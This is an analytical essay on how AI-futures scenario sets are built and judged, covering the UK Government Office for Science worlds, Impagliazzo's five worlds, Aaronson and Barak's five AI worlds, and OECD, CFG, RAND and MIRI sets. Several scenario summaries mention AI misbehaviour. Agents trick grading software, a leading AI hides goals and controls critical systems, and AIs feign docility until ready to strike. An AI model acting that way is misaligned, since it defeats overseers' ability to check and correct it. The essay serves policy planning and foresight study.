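Experts might decide that open access rules out reliable safety, because anyone who can download a model can also remove its safeguards. Capability, use and global cooperation can each still go either way, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds combine open access with reliable safety. Removing them leaves 24 of the 32 worlds. If the experts also rule out low capability with high use, they remove six more worlds, leaving 18. Eight worlds have that combination, but two were already removed. GO-Science went from 32 worlds to 13. If it did so only by excluding pairs, it must have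 excluded at least three, because excluding two pairs can remove at most 16 worlds.

When each factor has two possible outcomes, ruling out one pair of outcomes from different factors removes a quarter of all the combinations, however many factors there are. That is a lot to exclude because of one argument, and the argument in the example may be wrong. Open models might be safer than closed ones, because outsiders can examine them more thoroughly. If the experts were mistaken, no later step would restore the eight excluded worlds.

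It therefore helps when planners publish their reasons for excluding worlds, as the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, did for its own set. CFG used nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations. It dropped worlds in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone while America is less than a year ahead of China, unless a treaty coordinates development. That exclusion almost follows from the definitions. CFG also dropped worlds in which America and China race for AI supremacy before AI can speed up AI research, which relies on a guess about what governments will care about. It considered worlds with powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale plausible, but dropped them because it wanted fewer scenarios and thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers. Without the published reasons, a reader would probably assume that all the missing worlds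 were incoherent.

### The vote

After the consistency checks, GO-Science still had 13 worlds, and experts voted to help choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". Any of the 1,287 possible sets of five would have passed the checks, so the vote did much more than the checks to determine which futures British officials would plan for. GO-Science's description of its method gives no vote totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether an excluded world lost narrowly or had no support.

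Voting on individual worlds is also poorly suited to producing a diverse set, because diversity depends on how the worlds differ from one another. If most voters like dramatic worlds, five dramatic worlds may win. It would be better to ask people to vote on whole sets, or to pick the first world by vote and then choose others that differ widely from it.

GO-Science scored the five factors it selected on a scale from 1 to 5. Higher scores mean more capable AI, better safety, more open access, more use and closer cooperation.

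| World in the first edition | Capability | Safety | Access | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The set covers capability, access and safety well. But no world scores above 3 on global cooperation, so a department could not use the set to ask what Britain should do if governments worked closely together. The voters may not have caused this gap, because GO-Science had decided to leave out largely favourable worlds.

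### The 2026 edition

The Government Office for Science published a new set in June 2026. It worked with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The new edition has six uncertainties because the team separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI, which the 2023 edition had grouped together. The team also moved shortages of chips and data from the uncertainty about access to the one about capability, which the shortages affect more directly.

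Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5. The five worlds follow the three capability trajectories, with progress slowing in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continuing in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and accelerating sharply in Take-Off. The scores below come from the headings of the scenario narratives and sometimes differ from those elsewhere in the report. For example, Slow Burn scores 3 for distribution in its narrative but 2 in the annex on changes since the first edition.

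| World in the 2026 edition | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In *Slow Burn*, progress slows after 2028, firms limit what AI may do unsupervised, and a fall in the value of AI companies holds back the economy for a while. In *Open Frontier*, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with private ones. Businesses and criminals both adapt them cheaply, and operators occasionally lose control of a system.

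In *Augmented Growth*, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks. Firms use AI to produce more, new kinds of jobs appear, and unemployment stays stable. In *Transformation Economy*, AI is just as capable, but most firms automate the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the people replaced find new work. Two American companies control the leading systems. In *Take-Off*, AI overtakes experts in 2029. The leading AI acquired hidden goals during training and already controls critical systems.

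Pairing worlds within a trajectory is a good idea. The labour ministry can compare Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy and see that equally capable AI may leave unemployment stable or raise it to recession levels. Even with a better forecast of AI capability, the ministry would not know which to expect.

The Government Office for Science says it used the same method as before but describes no new round of elimination or voting. Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, and using every possible score would give 15,625. Four of the five new worlds are revisions of old ones, so the set is still shaped by choices that experts made in 2023, before several of the developments that prompted the new edition.

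### Leaving out policy and likelihood

The worlds are meant to exclude action by the UK government. If a world already contained a British licensing law for AI, a department could not use that world to find out what such a law would change. The worlds therefore show what might happen if the government did not act, though GO-Science admits that it is unlikely to do nothing before 2030. The first edition left out favourable worlds because most of the experts thought a good outcome would require government action, which the scenarios could not include.

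The 2026 edition includes Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities, which reintroduces some British policy. In that world, the Five Eyes countries have helped to set international safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain belongs to this intelligence alliance, so British officials must have agreed to something. A department testing a proposal for international standards would find standards already in place. The first edition's experts may have been right that a good world is hard to describe without policy. If so, the report could list the policies that each world assumes.

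The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods, arguing that scenarios are for uncertainty that people cannot resolve by calculating probabilities. CFG considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possibility rather than which was most probable. Still, one of the British report's main findings is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI until 2030. This makes Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies and countries compete, look less likely than some of the others.

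The worlds also overlap. According to the Government Office for Science, the real future will have elements of each and could move from one to another. A department can therefore add the market fall from Slow Burn to Augmented Growth and see how it would affect a plan. Overlap also makes it harder to tell which world has arrived. In 2030 an official could probably say how capable AI had become. But if Britain had the safety standards of Augmented Growth and the unemployment of Transformation Economy, the official could not say which of those worlds the country was in.

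### How the set aged

GO-Science built the first set in 2023, dated the report January 2024 and released it in April 2025. It replaced the set fourteen months later, and an annex to the new edition explains what changed.

"AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the Government Office for Science no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint outright. It cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The length of software tasks that leading systems could complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Even in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

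The adoption score for this world nevertheless fell from 2 to 1. On the 2026 scale, a 1 means the lowest plausible adoption by 2030, which is still widespread use. Capability fell from 3 in AI "Wild West" to 1 in its successor, Open Frontier, because the scenario now represents a slowdown. The scores measure each world against what people expect at the time, so comparing them across editions can mislead. A department that tested a policy in 2025 would have to read the new narratives and repeat the test.

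Some revisions corrected mistakes. The scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scored only 3 for use, which was too low because AI cannot displace workers across the economy unless many firms adopt it. Its successor, "Transformation Economy", scores 5.

The merger of two worlds is harder to defend. The Government Office for Science combined Unpredictable Advanced AI with Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge to make Take-Off because the two overlapped. Both were about highly capable AI that might not do what people intended. But their scores were far apart. Unpredictable Advanced AI had 5 for access, 1 for safety and 2 for use, while Knife's Edge had 1, 4 and 5. Take-Off keeps the restricted access and heavy use of Knife's Edge and the poor safety of Unpredictable Advanced AI. The merger removed a future in which very capable models were open to anyone and relatively few people used them.

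No world in the 2026 set replaces it. The models in Open Frontier are open, but their capability score is 1. The set also has no world in which AI is capable but little used, since every world with a capability score of 3 or more scores 4 or 5 for adoption. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that this could happen if costs, laws or habits held firms back. The labour ministry would need to write that world itself. It matters to the ministry because a large retraining programme would come too early if, in 2030, AI could do most clerical work but insurers still employed clerks.

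### What departments have done with the worlds

The Government Office for Science hopes the scenarios will become a shared baseline for planning across government. It reports that departments have widely used the 2023 set to test policies and that the set is in regular demand, but it does not name the policies or say how they changed. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists questions for departments to ask about each world, such as what would become easier or harder. It also gives no example of a changed plan, but it appeared only three weeks after the new edition, before many departments could have used it.

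The only detailed case comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. Its staff assumed that advanced AI would arrive, because they thought the important question was how the health system would use it. They kept the worlds Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. They also reinterpreted the uncertainties for their own field. Global cooperation, for example, came to include whether Britain builds or buys its AI. Then they interviewed people from the AI industry, clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the worlds were credible, and revised them in response.

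This is sensible work, and it shows that a department can adapt a general set instead of starting from scratch. But the case study does not name a health policy that changed. The department also dropped both worlds in which AI progress slows. A hospital plan that relies on AI to relieve staff shortages should be tested against at least one future in which the AI isn't good enough. The Government Office for Science encourages departments to adapt the scenarios, and adapting them this freely may make them more useful. But two departments can then both say they tested their plans against the government's scenarios when they used different futures.

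### Fifteen million combinations

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied morphological analysis to a much larger problem. The three researchers worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff. They divided the future of advanced AI into 14 dimensions, each with three or four possible conditions. Some dimensions concern the technology, such as how suddenly it improves, and others concern competition between countries or the means of controlling AI. The dimension for when general AI arrives has three conditions: in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, and in over 40 years.

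Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. The text counts 47 conditions, but this calculation and the published results both have 46. *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, an earlier call for survey participants, describes 13 dimensions and 43 conditions. Adding one more dimension with three conditions to that set triples the number of combinations.

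Fifteen million worlds are too many for people to read or vote on, so it helps to check pairs of conditions instead. There are only 981 pairs of conditions from different dimensions. That is still too many for a one-day workshop, so Kilian and colleagues used a survey and a computer. They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online AI safety forums to rate each condition separately. They received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact on security and stability. Impact was harder to judge, as some respondents told them.

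They then removed illogical pairs and averaged the two conditions' ratings in each remaining pair. To group pairs with similar averages, they used k-means, an algorithm that sorts items into a fixed number of groups so that each item is as close as possible to the average of its group. They planned to build the scenarios from these groups.

Averaging the likelihoods of two conditions does not show whether they fit together. Respondents gave low capability a likelihood of 0.27, a slow transition 0.33 and a fast take-off 0.45. Low capability with a slow transition makes sense and averages 0.30. Low capability with a fast take-off averages 0.36, although it makes little sense because a fast take-off is a sudden leap in capability. Whether the resulting worlds are coherent therefore depends on how strictly the researchers removed illogical pairs beforehand.

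The ratings are best read as a ranking of how plausible each condition seemed in 2022. Kilian and colleagues sometimes write them as percentages, but they are not probabilities, because the three possible dates for general AI received 42, 66 and 43 per cent, which add up to 151. Respondents put "under 20 years" last of the three.

The user also decides how many worlds the algorithm produces by setting the number of groups. Kilian and colleagues suggest two to four for detailed stories or four to ten for narrower ones, so the same survey could produce three worlds or nine. CFG aimed for about ten to avoid overwhelming its readers. Other computer methods begin with a particular plan and search for the conditions in which it fails, but someone still has to decide how many of those failures to show decision-makers.

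## Which sets of AI worlds have been proposed, and what makes one useful?

Experts and computers can cut millions of combinations down to five or ten worlds, but planners may not be able to use the result. A set from computer science makes a good standard of comparison. Russell Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five worlds we might live in, depending on how hard certain problems are for computers. Two other computer scientists later tried to do the same for AI.

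### Impagliazzo's five worlds

The worlds concern problems whose answers are easy to check. A large sudoku may take a very long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished one quickly. Computer scientists call the class of such problems *NP*, and the class of problems a computer can solve quickly *P*. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same.

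Impagliazzo explains the stakes with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a boy amazed his teacher by adding the numbers from 1 to 100 almost instantly. In Impagliazzo's version, the teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge. He needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer he can show the class afterwards.

In *Algorithmica*, P equals NP, or near enough. Gauss can turn any method for checking an answer into a method for finding one, so Grouse cannot stump him. Computers design perfect chip layouts and find a theorem's proof in roughly the time it takes to write it out. But anyone can break any code, and people can prove who they are only by physical means.

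In *Heuristica*, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might search for a week to find a problem that Gauss could not solve in a day. Most practical problems are easy, but solving times can grow quickly when each problem arises from the answer to the last. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up. If the first problem takes one hour to think up and two to solve, the second takes three hours to reach and six more to solve. The solving time triples with each problem, so the eleventh takes 59,049 times as long to solve as the first. Codes are still of little use, because an eavesdropper needs about as much time to break one as its user needs to create it.

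Impagliazzo considers *Pessiland* the worst of the five worlds. Grouse can easily produce problems that defeat Gauss, but he can't solve them either, because Pessiland has no *one-way functions*, calculations that are easy to do and hard to undo. Many useful problems have no quick solution, but cryptographers don't benefit, because a problem that nobody can solve can't be used to tell a legitimate user from an eavesdropper.

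In *Minicrypt*, one-way functions exist. Grouse picks a number, applies one to it, and asks Gauss to find a number that gives the same result. People can sign messages electronically. Two people who already share a secret can talk privately over an open line, but strangers cannot establish a shared secret over that line.

In *Cryptomania*, Grouse and his pet student can talk aloud in class and agree on a problem that both can answer and Gauss can't. This is public-key cryptography, which protects most purchases on the internet. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world, but he called public-key cryptography "fragile at best". Every system he considered secure relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a related problem, and nobody had proved that either was hard. Cryptographers have since built systems on other problems, which haven't been proved hard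 either.

| World | What is true there | What someone would have to find or prove |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Every NP problem has a quick solution | A quick method for one of the hardest NP problems |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but they are easy on average | A quick method for almost all cases of certain key problems, and proof that the worst cases are hard |
| Pessiland | NP problems are hard on average, and there are no one-way functions | A way to undo one particular function, and an NP problem that is hard on average |
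| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | A function that nobody can undo quickly, and a way to break every method of agreeing on a secret in public |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | One secure method of agreeing on a secret in public |

### Why the scheme works

Each world starts from a mathematical statement, from which its consequences for computing and cryptography follow. A short series of yes-or-no questions leads to exactly one world. Are all NP problems easy? If not, are they easy on average? If not, do one-way functions exist? If they do, is public-key cryptography possible? MIT lecture notes therefore state that we live in exactly one of the five worlds and do not know which.

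The boundaries are a little less sharp than this suggests. Impagliazzo doesn't specify what kind of computer he means, or whether it could be a quantum computer. He also ignores the possibility that a method works quickly only for problems of certain sizes, which would move us between worlds as technology advanced. A mathematician could close these gaps with a stricter definition.

He also tests whether a world is possible by checking whether mathematicians can describe an imaginary computer, with a magic subroutine, for which the world's assumptions hold. If they can, the usual methods of proof cannot rule the world out. For Heuristica, he knew of such a computer only under a looser definition of "easy on average". The British experts who struck out incoherent combinations for the Government Office for Science had the same aim but had to rely on judgement.

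Thirty years later, nobody has proved which world we live in, and the predicted consequences of each world are poor clues. Impagliazzo wrote that in Algorithmica a computer could learn to parse English from examples alone. Neural networks now do this with methods that don't depend on P equaling NP, so their success is no evidence that it does. Someone who had chosen this ability in 1995 as a signpost for Algorithmica would now wrongly conclude that we live there.

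The names have lasted anyway. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, a 2004 post on the blog Computational Complexity, explained them nine years after Impagliazzo introduced them, and in 2009 the computer scientist Boaz Barak helped organise a workshop about the five worlds.

### Five worlds of AI

In 2023 Barak and Scott Aaronson, also a computer scientist, joked that AI still lacked an essay of this kind. Their *Five Worlds of AI* first sets aside a future in which AI fizzles out. Its flowchart then sorts the remaining futures by whether civilisation will recognisably continue and whether the result will be good.

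| World | What happens | What regulation should do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI runs out of steam and disappoints, much as nuclear power did | Little depends on it |
| Futurama | AI matters as much as the industrial revolution, remains a tool, and does more good than harm | Require trials before mass release, strengthen defences against misuse, and stop power from concentrating |
| AI-Dystopia | The technology is similar, but it serves surveillance, destroys jobs and enriches a tiny elite | Prevent this world through antitrust and open-science rules |
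| Singularia | AI improves itself, becomes like an alien civilisation, and treats people kindly | Nothing, or speed things up |
| Paperclipalypse | Self-improving AI kills everyone, out of hostility or indifference | Perhaps impose a worldwide halt by military force |

The policy for Futurama resembles the way most democracies treat cryptography. They allow it even though criminals use it, because keeping it from ordinary citizens would do more harm than good. Aaronson and Barak would still restrict or delay the release of some AI systems, just as security researchers who find a way to break into software withhold or delay publishing the details.

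They are more pessimistic about rules for Paperclipalypse. If almost anyone with a few billion dollars can build an AI that destroys the world, ordinary regulation might delay the end by a few years at most. They suggest that people might concentrate on the other worlds, however likely this one is. One reader replied that a few extra years would be a gigantic gain, as they would be for a terminally ill patient. The suggestion also leaves out rules made earlier, which might reduce the chance of ending up in Paperclipalypse.

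Aaronson and Barak note the main difference between their worlds and Impagliazzo's. His worlds correspond to mathematical facts, so we have always lived in one of them without knowing which. The course of AI also depends on laws, discoveries and social choices, so the world could end up as a mixture of their five, move from one to another, or become something they did not describe. They chose extreme cases and gave no probabilities.

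They also admit that one person could call a future Futurama while another calls the same future AI-Dystopia, just as people now disagree about whether modern capitalism has lifted billions out of poverty or entrenched inequality. Evidence about AI would not settle this, because the disagreement is about values.

### The trouble with sorting by outcome

In a comment on the post, Daniel Paleka objected that the scheme sorts outcomes rather than the worlds that lead to them. Two nearly identical worlds could end up in different classes because one person made a different decision. The five examples are so far apart that readers may not notice how tangled the boundaries between the classes are. Paleka argued that a planner cannot act on such a classification.

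A regulator who wants to know whether AI is heading for Futurama or AI-Dystopia offers an easy test of the objection. For the regulator, these are two possible results of the same situation. Both involve the same technology but differ in who benefits, which the regulator's own decisions help determine. Aaronson and Barak prescribe a single policy for the two, since the rules in Futurama are there partly to prevent AI-Dystopia.

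Singularia and Paperclipalypse require opposite policies, but a regulator cannot tell which is coming. In the version of Paperclipalypse that Aaronson and Barak call canonical, the AIs pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to strike, so the evidence beforehand would look like Futurama.

The objection is weaker against the other half of the scheme, because whether AI fizzles, remains a tool or begins to improve itself is a question about the technology, and the answer changes what a regulator should do. Another reader argued that the antitrust and open-science rules proposed for Futurama would be catastrophic if AI were heading towards Paperclipalypse, because they would leave several evenly matched developers racing one another. Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about AI's course can justify opposite rules, and concluded that the world should move slowly and cautiously with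 AI regulation. That doesn't quite follow, because moving slowly is also a policy, and it suits some of the five worlds much better than others.

So Paleka is right about the question of whether the result will be good, but mostly wrong about how far the technology goes. The scheme would be better if it replaced the first question with one about causes. Cass-Beggs and da Mota did roughly this for their Canadian workshop, where the worlds differed in how reliably people could control AI and how many developers were at the frontier. An official can gather evidence on both before knowing the outcome.

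Sorting worlds by outcome still helps people understand a disagreement. One reader noticed that some people who worry about AI compare Futurama with AI-Dystopia, while others compare Singularia with Paperclipalypse, which would explain why they seldom agree.

### What a useful set needs

These two schemes suggest five tests for any set of worlds. The labour ministry with the retraining budget shows why each matters.

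- **Clear boundaries.** Two officials with the same facts in 2030 should put the world in the same class. They could do this for "AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks" but probably not for "AI has been good for workers".
- **Coverage.** Any future that would ruin the plan should resemble at least one of the worlds.
- **Different actions.** If the ministry would spend the same money on the same courses in two worlds, it can merge them.
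- **Early signs.** Something observable should separate the worlds while the ministry can still change its budget, and it should be unlikely to happen in the wrong world.
- **Few enough to remember.** Officials who need to look up the worlds will not use them in a meeting.

Impagliazzo's set does very well on all of these except early signs. A set for AI can't match it on boundaries or coverage, because no one can prove that a society has exactly five possible futures. The AI set might do better on early signs, since people test AI systems all the time.

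The tests also conflict. Better coverage requires more worlds, and the clearest boundaries between worlds tend to be technical measurements, from which planners can learn little about jobs or laws. A set can also suit one planner but not another, because planners cannot test a policy in a world that already includes it, as with the British worlds.

### Sets that begin with the speed of progress

The simplest recent set comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. They interviewed experts, reviewed the evidence up to October 2025, and concluded that none of the four could be ruled out. The OECD says the work also contributed to the International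 AI Safety Report 2026.

Hobbs and colleagues set unusually clear boundaries between their paths by attaching numbers to each one. They use nine indicators to rate AI's abilities, from language to handling objects, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In late 2024, the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Hobbs and colleagues also estimate the longest task AI could complete at least half the time in mid-2030, measured by how long a human expert would need. For driving, they instead estimate how long a car could go without human intervention.

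| Type of task | Stalls | Slows | Continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Challenging mathematics | 3 hours | 17 days | Over 1 month |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over 1 month |
| Navigating websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Driving | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |
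| PhD-level science questions | 1 day | Over 1 month | 1 month |

In Progress Accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all of the nine abilities, though robots still lag in many jobs.

Most of these measures would clearly distinguish the worlds by 2030. Science questions would not, since the figure for Progress Slows is, oddly, at least as high as the one for Progress Continues. Telling the paths apart early would be harder. In Progress Continues, the length of software tasks that AI can handle doubles every seven months. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer. If that means 30 per cent longer than the previous doubling, and both paths start from two hours, AI would reach 6.6 hours after one year on the faster path and 5.9 on the slower one. Measurement error could easily hide that difference. After two years the figures would be about 21 and 13 hours, and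 an observer could begin to tell which path AI was on.

The four paths leave out who owns the systems, who uses them and what governments do. The labour ministry can use the paths to see how capable AI might be, but it still has to work out what happens to clerks.

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) defines four worlds by how fast AI progresses and how well workers are prepared for it. Fast progress leads to "Supercharged Progress" if workers are ready and the "Age of Displacement" if they aren't. Slower progress leads to the "Co-Pilot Economy" if they are and "Stalled Progress" if they aren't.

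The subject suits the labour ministry well, but the second axis, how ready workers are, depends partly on the retraining the ministry is budgeting for. If the ministry tests its budget in Supercharged Progress, which assumes workers are already trained, it will conclude that more courses are unnecessary. An insurer deciding how many clerks to hire can use the set without this problem, because no single insurer determines how well prepared the national workforce is.

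The first question in *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is also about speed: whether AI that automates research leads to rapid growth in capability. The second is whether one actor dominates development or several compete. CFG developed the set between August 2024 and April 2025 from an initial list of 25 factors. It has five scenarios, each with two endings.

In the scenario "Plateau", developers have used up the best data on the internet by 2026. They train AI agents with software that marks their work, but the agents learn to trick it. Early in 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, "A bright winter", the new system disappoints, investors flee, and people get used to cheap, modest and useful AI. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", the new system works. A rival releases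 a comparable model that anyone can download, a group of researchers removes its safeguards, and criminals use it for a wave of automated attacks.

The two endings address Paleka's objection by showing that one event can make nearly identical worlds diverge, whereas Aaronson and Barak's scheme would put the results in separate categories. The endings also call for different policies. Open models keep prices low in the bright winter, while in the other ending the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models.

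But the name "Plateau" no longer fits once a breakthrough restarts progress. A planner who saw FrontierAI succeed in 2027 would reasonably think the scenario no longer applied. The split also comes late for anyone deciding in 2026 whether to allow open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

In another of the five, "Big AI", a few companies provide capable agents that still need human oversight. Deepfake crises push the United States towards restricting open models in 2027. One ending follows the growth of an economy run on digital workers, and in the other the companies become too powerful even for governments to challenge. Restricting open models might have contained the mayhem ending of Plateau, but here it helps the companies gain that power. The two scenarios are therefore more useful together than separately for testing a ban on open models.

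### Sets that begin with power or policy

For the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 26 people and described eight futures. They assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world, and they chose the futures for their impact, not their likelihood. The futures differ mainly in whether development is centralised in one actor or spread among several and in who ends up with more power, and only a little in speed.

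| Who gains power | Several developers compete | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The power axis sorts scenarios by outcome, so Paleka's objection applies here too. Someone who learns that five companies are close to AGI can rule out half the table but still has four very different futures left. Pavel and colleagues partly make up for this by listing the assumptions behind each scenario, which an official can monitor. The coalition of democracies, for example, depends on defensive military uses of AGI keeping pace with offensive ones.

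That scenario also includes much of the policy an American official might want to test. In it, Washington and its allies already restrict access to chips, and European regulators have joined a common approach. An official could not use it to find out whether export controls work, because it assumes they do. Pavel and colleagues recognise that the two axes influence each other and that American policy can affect how centralised development becomes.

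Their set also clearly reflects an American perspective. They considered a future in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power over everyone else, but covered it within other scenarios because such gains usually favour one side. That future might be the most important one for Brazil or Canada.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless people stop its development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher describe four scenarios that differ in how governments respond. In the first, which they argue for, countries jointly build the means to shut down dangerous AI and then halt its development. In the other three, the United States races ahead with a national project, governments regulate companies lightly, or rival states hold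 each other back by threatening sabotage.

These worlds are mostly strategies, and the set is best for comparing them. It would be circular for the American government to test a national AI project against a world defined by such a project. But for the labour ministry of a smaller country, these worlds are outside conditions. The ministry cannot decide whether the United States launches a national project, but it might well want to know what would happen to office work if that project took in all the best systems and made them unavailable to others.

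The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial technology, describes only two worlds in *AI Pathways*. In "Tool AI", society builds powerful but controllable tools and holds back from highly autonomous agents. In "d/acc", many groups develop decentralised technologies that favour defence over attack. Both worlds are hopeful, so the set is normative. It can help people decide what to aim for, but not what to do if others build autonomous agents anyway.

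### How the sets compare

The table applies the tests to all these sets and to the 2026 British scenarios. The number after each name is how many worlds the set contains.

| Set | What divides the worlds | Boundaries | An important gap | Different actions | Early signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Barak: 5 | Size of the change, and whether it is good | Vague, because they depend on values | Vast change that is neither clearly good nor bad | Yes, sometimes opposite ones | Poor where they matter most |
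| Hobbs and colleagues, OECD: 4 | Speed of progress | Clearest of all | Who owns and uses AI | Left to the reader | Good, though slow to separate some paths |
| Centre for Future Generations: 5, with 10 endings | Speed, and number of leading developers | Blurred when a story changes course | Powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale | Yes, especially on open models | Many dated events, but the endings split late |
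| World Economic Forum: 4 | Speed, and readiness of workers | A matter of degree | Loss of control over AI | Yes for employers, circular for a labour ministry | Fair for speed, slow for jobs |
| Pavel and colleagues, RAND: 8 | Centralisation, and who gains power | Clear for developers, vague for power | AGI that never arrives for technical reasons | Yes, but some worlds already contain the policy | Assumptions that officials can watch |
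| Barnett and Scher, MIRI: 4 | How governments respond | Fairly clear | AI that never becomes dangerous | The worlds are largely actions themselves | Laws, treaties and sabotage |
| Foresight Institute: 2 | The kind of AI that people build | Fairly clear | Any bad future | Yes, but only as a choice of goals | What developers release |
| Government Office for Science: 5 | Capability and five other factors | The worlds overlap | Capable AI that few people use | Yes | Good for capability |

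No set does well on every test. The OECD's is the best for following the technology, while CFG's is more helpful for choosing policies because its stories include companies, governments and the public. RAND's eight worlds are probably too many to remember, although its grid makes them easier to find again. The OECD's set also grows to twelve worlds if a reader counts the two variations on each path.

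### What most sets share, and what they miss

Five of the eight sets in the table sort worlds at least partly by how far or how fast AI advances, as did the Canadian workshop's five worlds. Most of these sets range from disappointing AI to superhuman AI. A planner who reads several will therefore find less variety than the number of titles suggests. The sets also draw on many of the same experts and publications. Pavel and colleagues warn that their scenarios may share any blind spots their interviewees had.

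Scenarios should include the speed of AI progress, since it affects almost every plan. But a single scale of speed leaves out the possibility that AI advances quickly at some things and slowly at others. Hobbs and colleagues cover this possibility in their variations on the main paths. "Digital Only AI" is a version of Progress Continues, and in "Simple Robots", a version of Progress Slows, robots can work amid clutter and changing weather. The labour ministry should probably pay more attention to these variations than to the four main paths. If AI can do office work but robots remain clumsy, retraining clerks as electricians makes sense. But if robots improve as well, the ministry could spend years moving people from one threatened job to another.

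Another common gap is a future that is transformed but neither wonderful nor terrible. A reader of Aaronson and Barak's post objected that none of their five worlds was like this. Aaronson replied that the post already allowed for people to disagree about whether a future was Futurama or AI-Dystopia. The reader answered, fairly, that this covered only moderate change, and plotted the five worlds by the amount of change and by how good it was. Every world with extreme change was either extremely good or extremely bad, and none was mixed. Writers may avoid the mixed case because it is hard to name and has no obvious moral. For a finance ministry, it could be quite ordinary, with enormous growth, half the tax base gone, and voters who disagree about whether life has improved.

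Deliberate halts are also rare. They appear in RAND's and MIRI's sets, but the sets that start from the speed of progress usually attribute a slowdown to shortages of data, money or ideas. The OECD mentions that policy or public caution could stall progress, but doesn't make this a separate world. The distinction matters for planning because a shortage of data might leave existing systems cheap and widely available, whereas a political halt might come with strict limits on using them.

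### Does "Progress Stalls" survive 2026?

The OECD's slowest scenario, Progress Stalls, already looked doubtful when it came out in February 2026. In it, the best AI systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert four hours. Hobbs and colleagues reached the four-hour figure by doubling what systems could do when they wrote. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, puts the figure for February 2026 at 12 hours.

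Such estimates are rough, but the four-hour limit can hold only if METR has overstated the length threefold or the best systems get worse. As written, the Progress Stalls scenario has failed on the software measure.

The same result fits poorly with the faster paths. The OECD appears to count 24 hours of work as a day, because two hours doubled every seven months from October 2025 comes to about 565 hours by mid-2030, or roughly 24 such days. By that count, AI had covered a quarter of the distance to the 2030 figure for Progress Slows within months. Under Progress Continues, AI would not have reached 12 hours until the spring of 2027. This doesn't establish that the world is in Progress Accelerates, which requires AI to match people at most or all abilities, including social ones. Developers can also train AI especially well on software, because a computer can check whether the code works.

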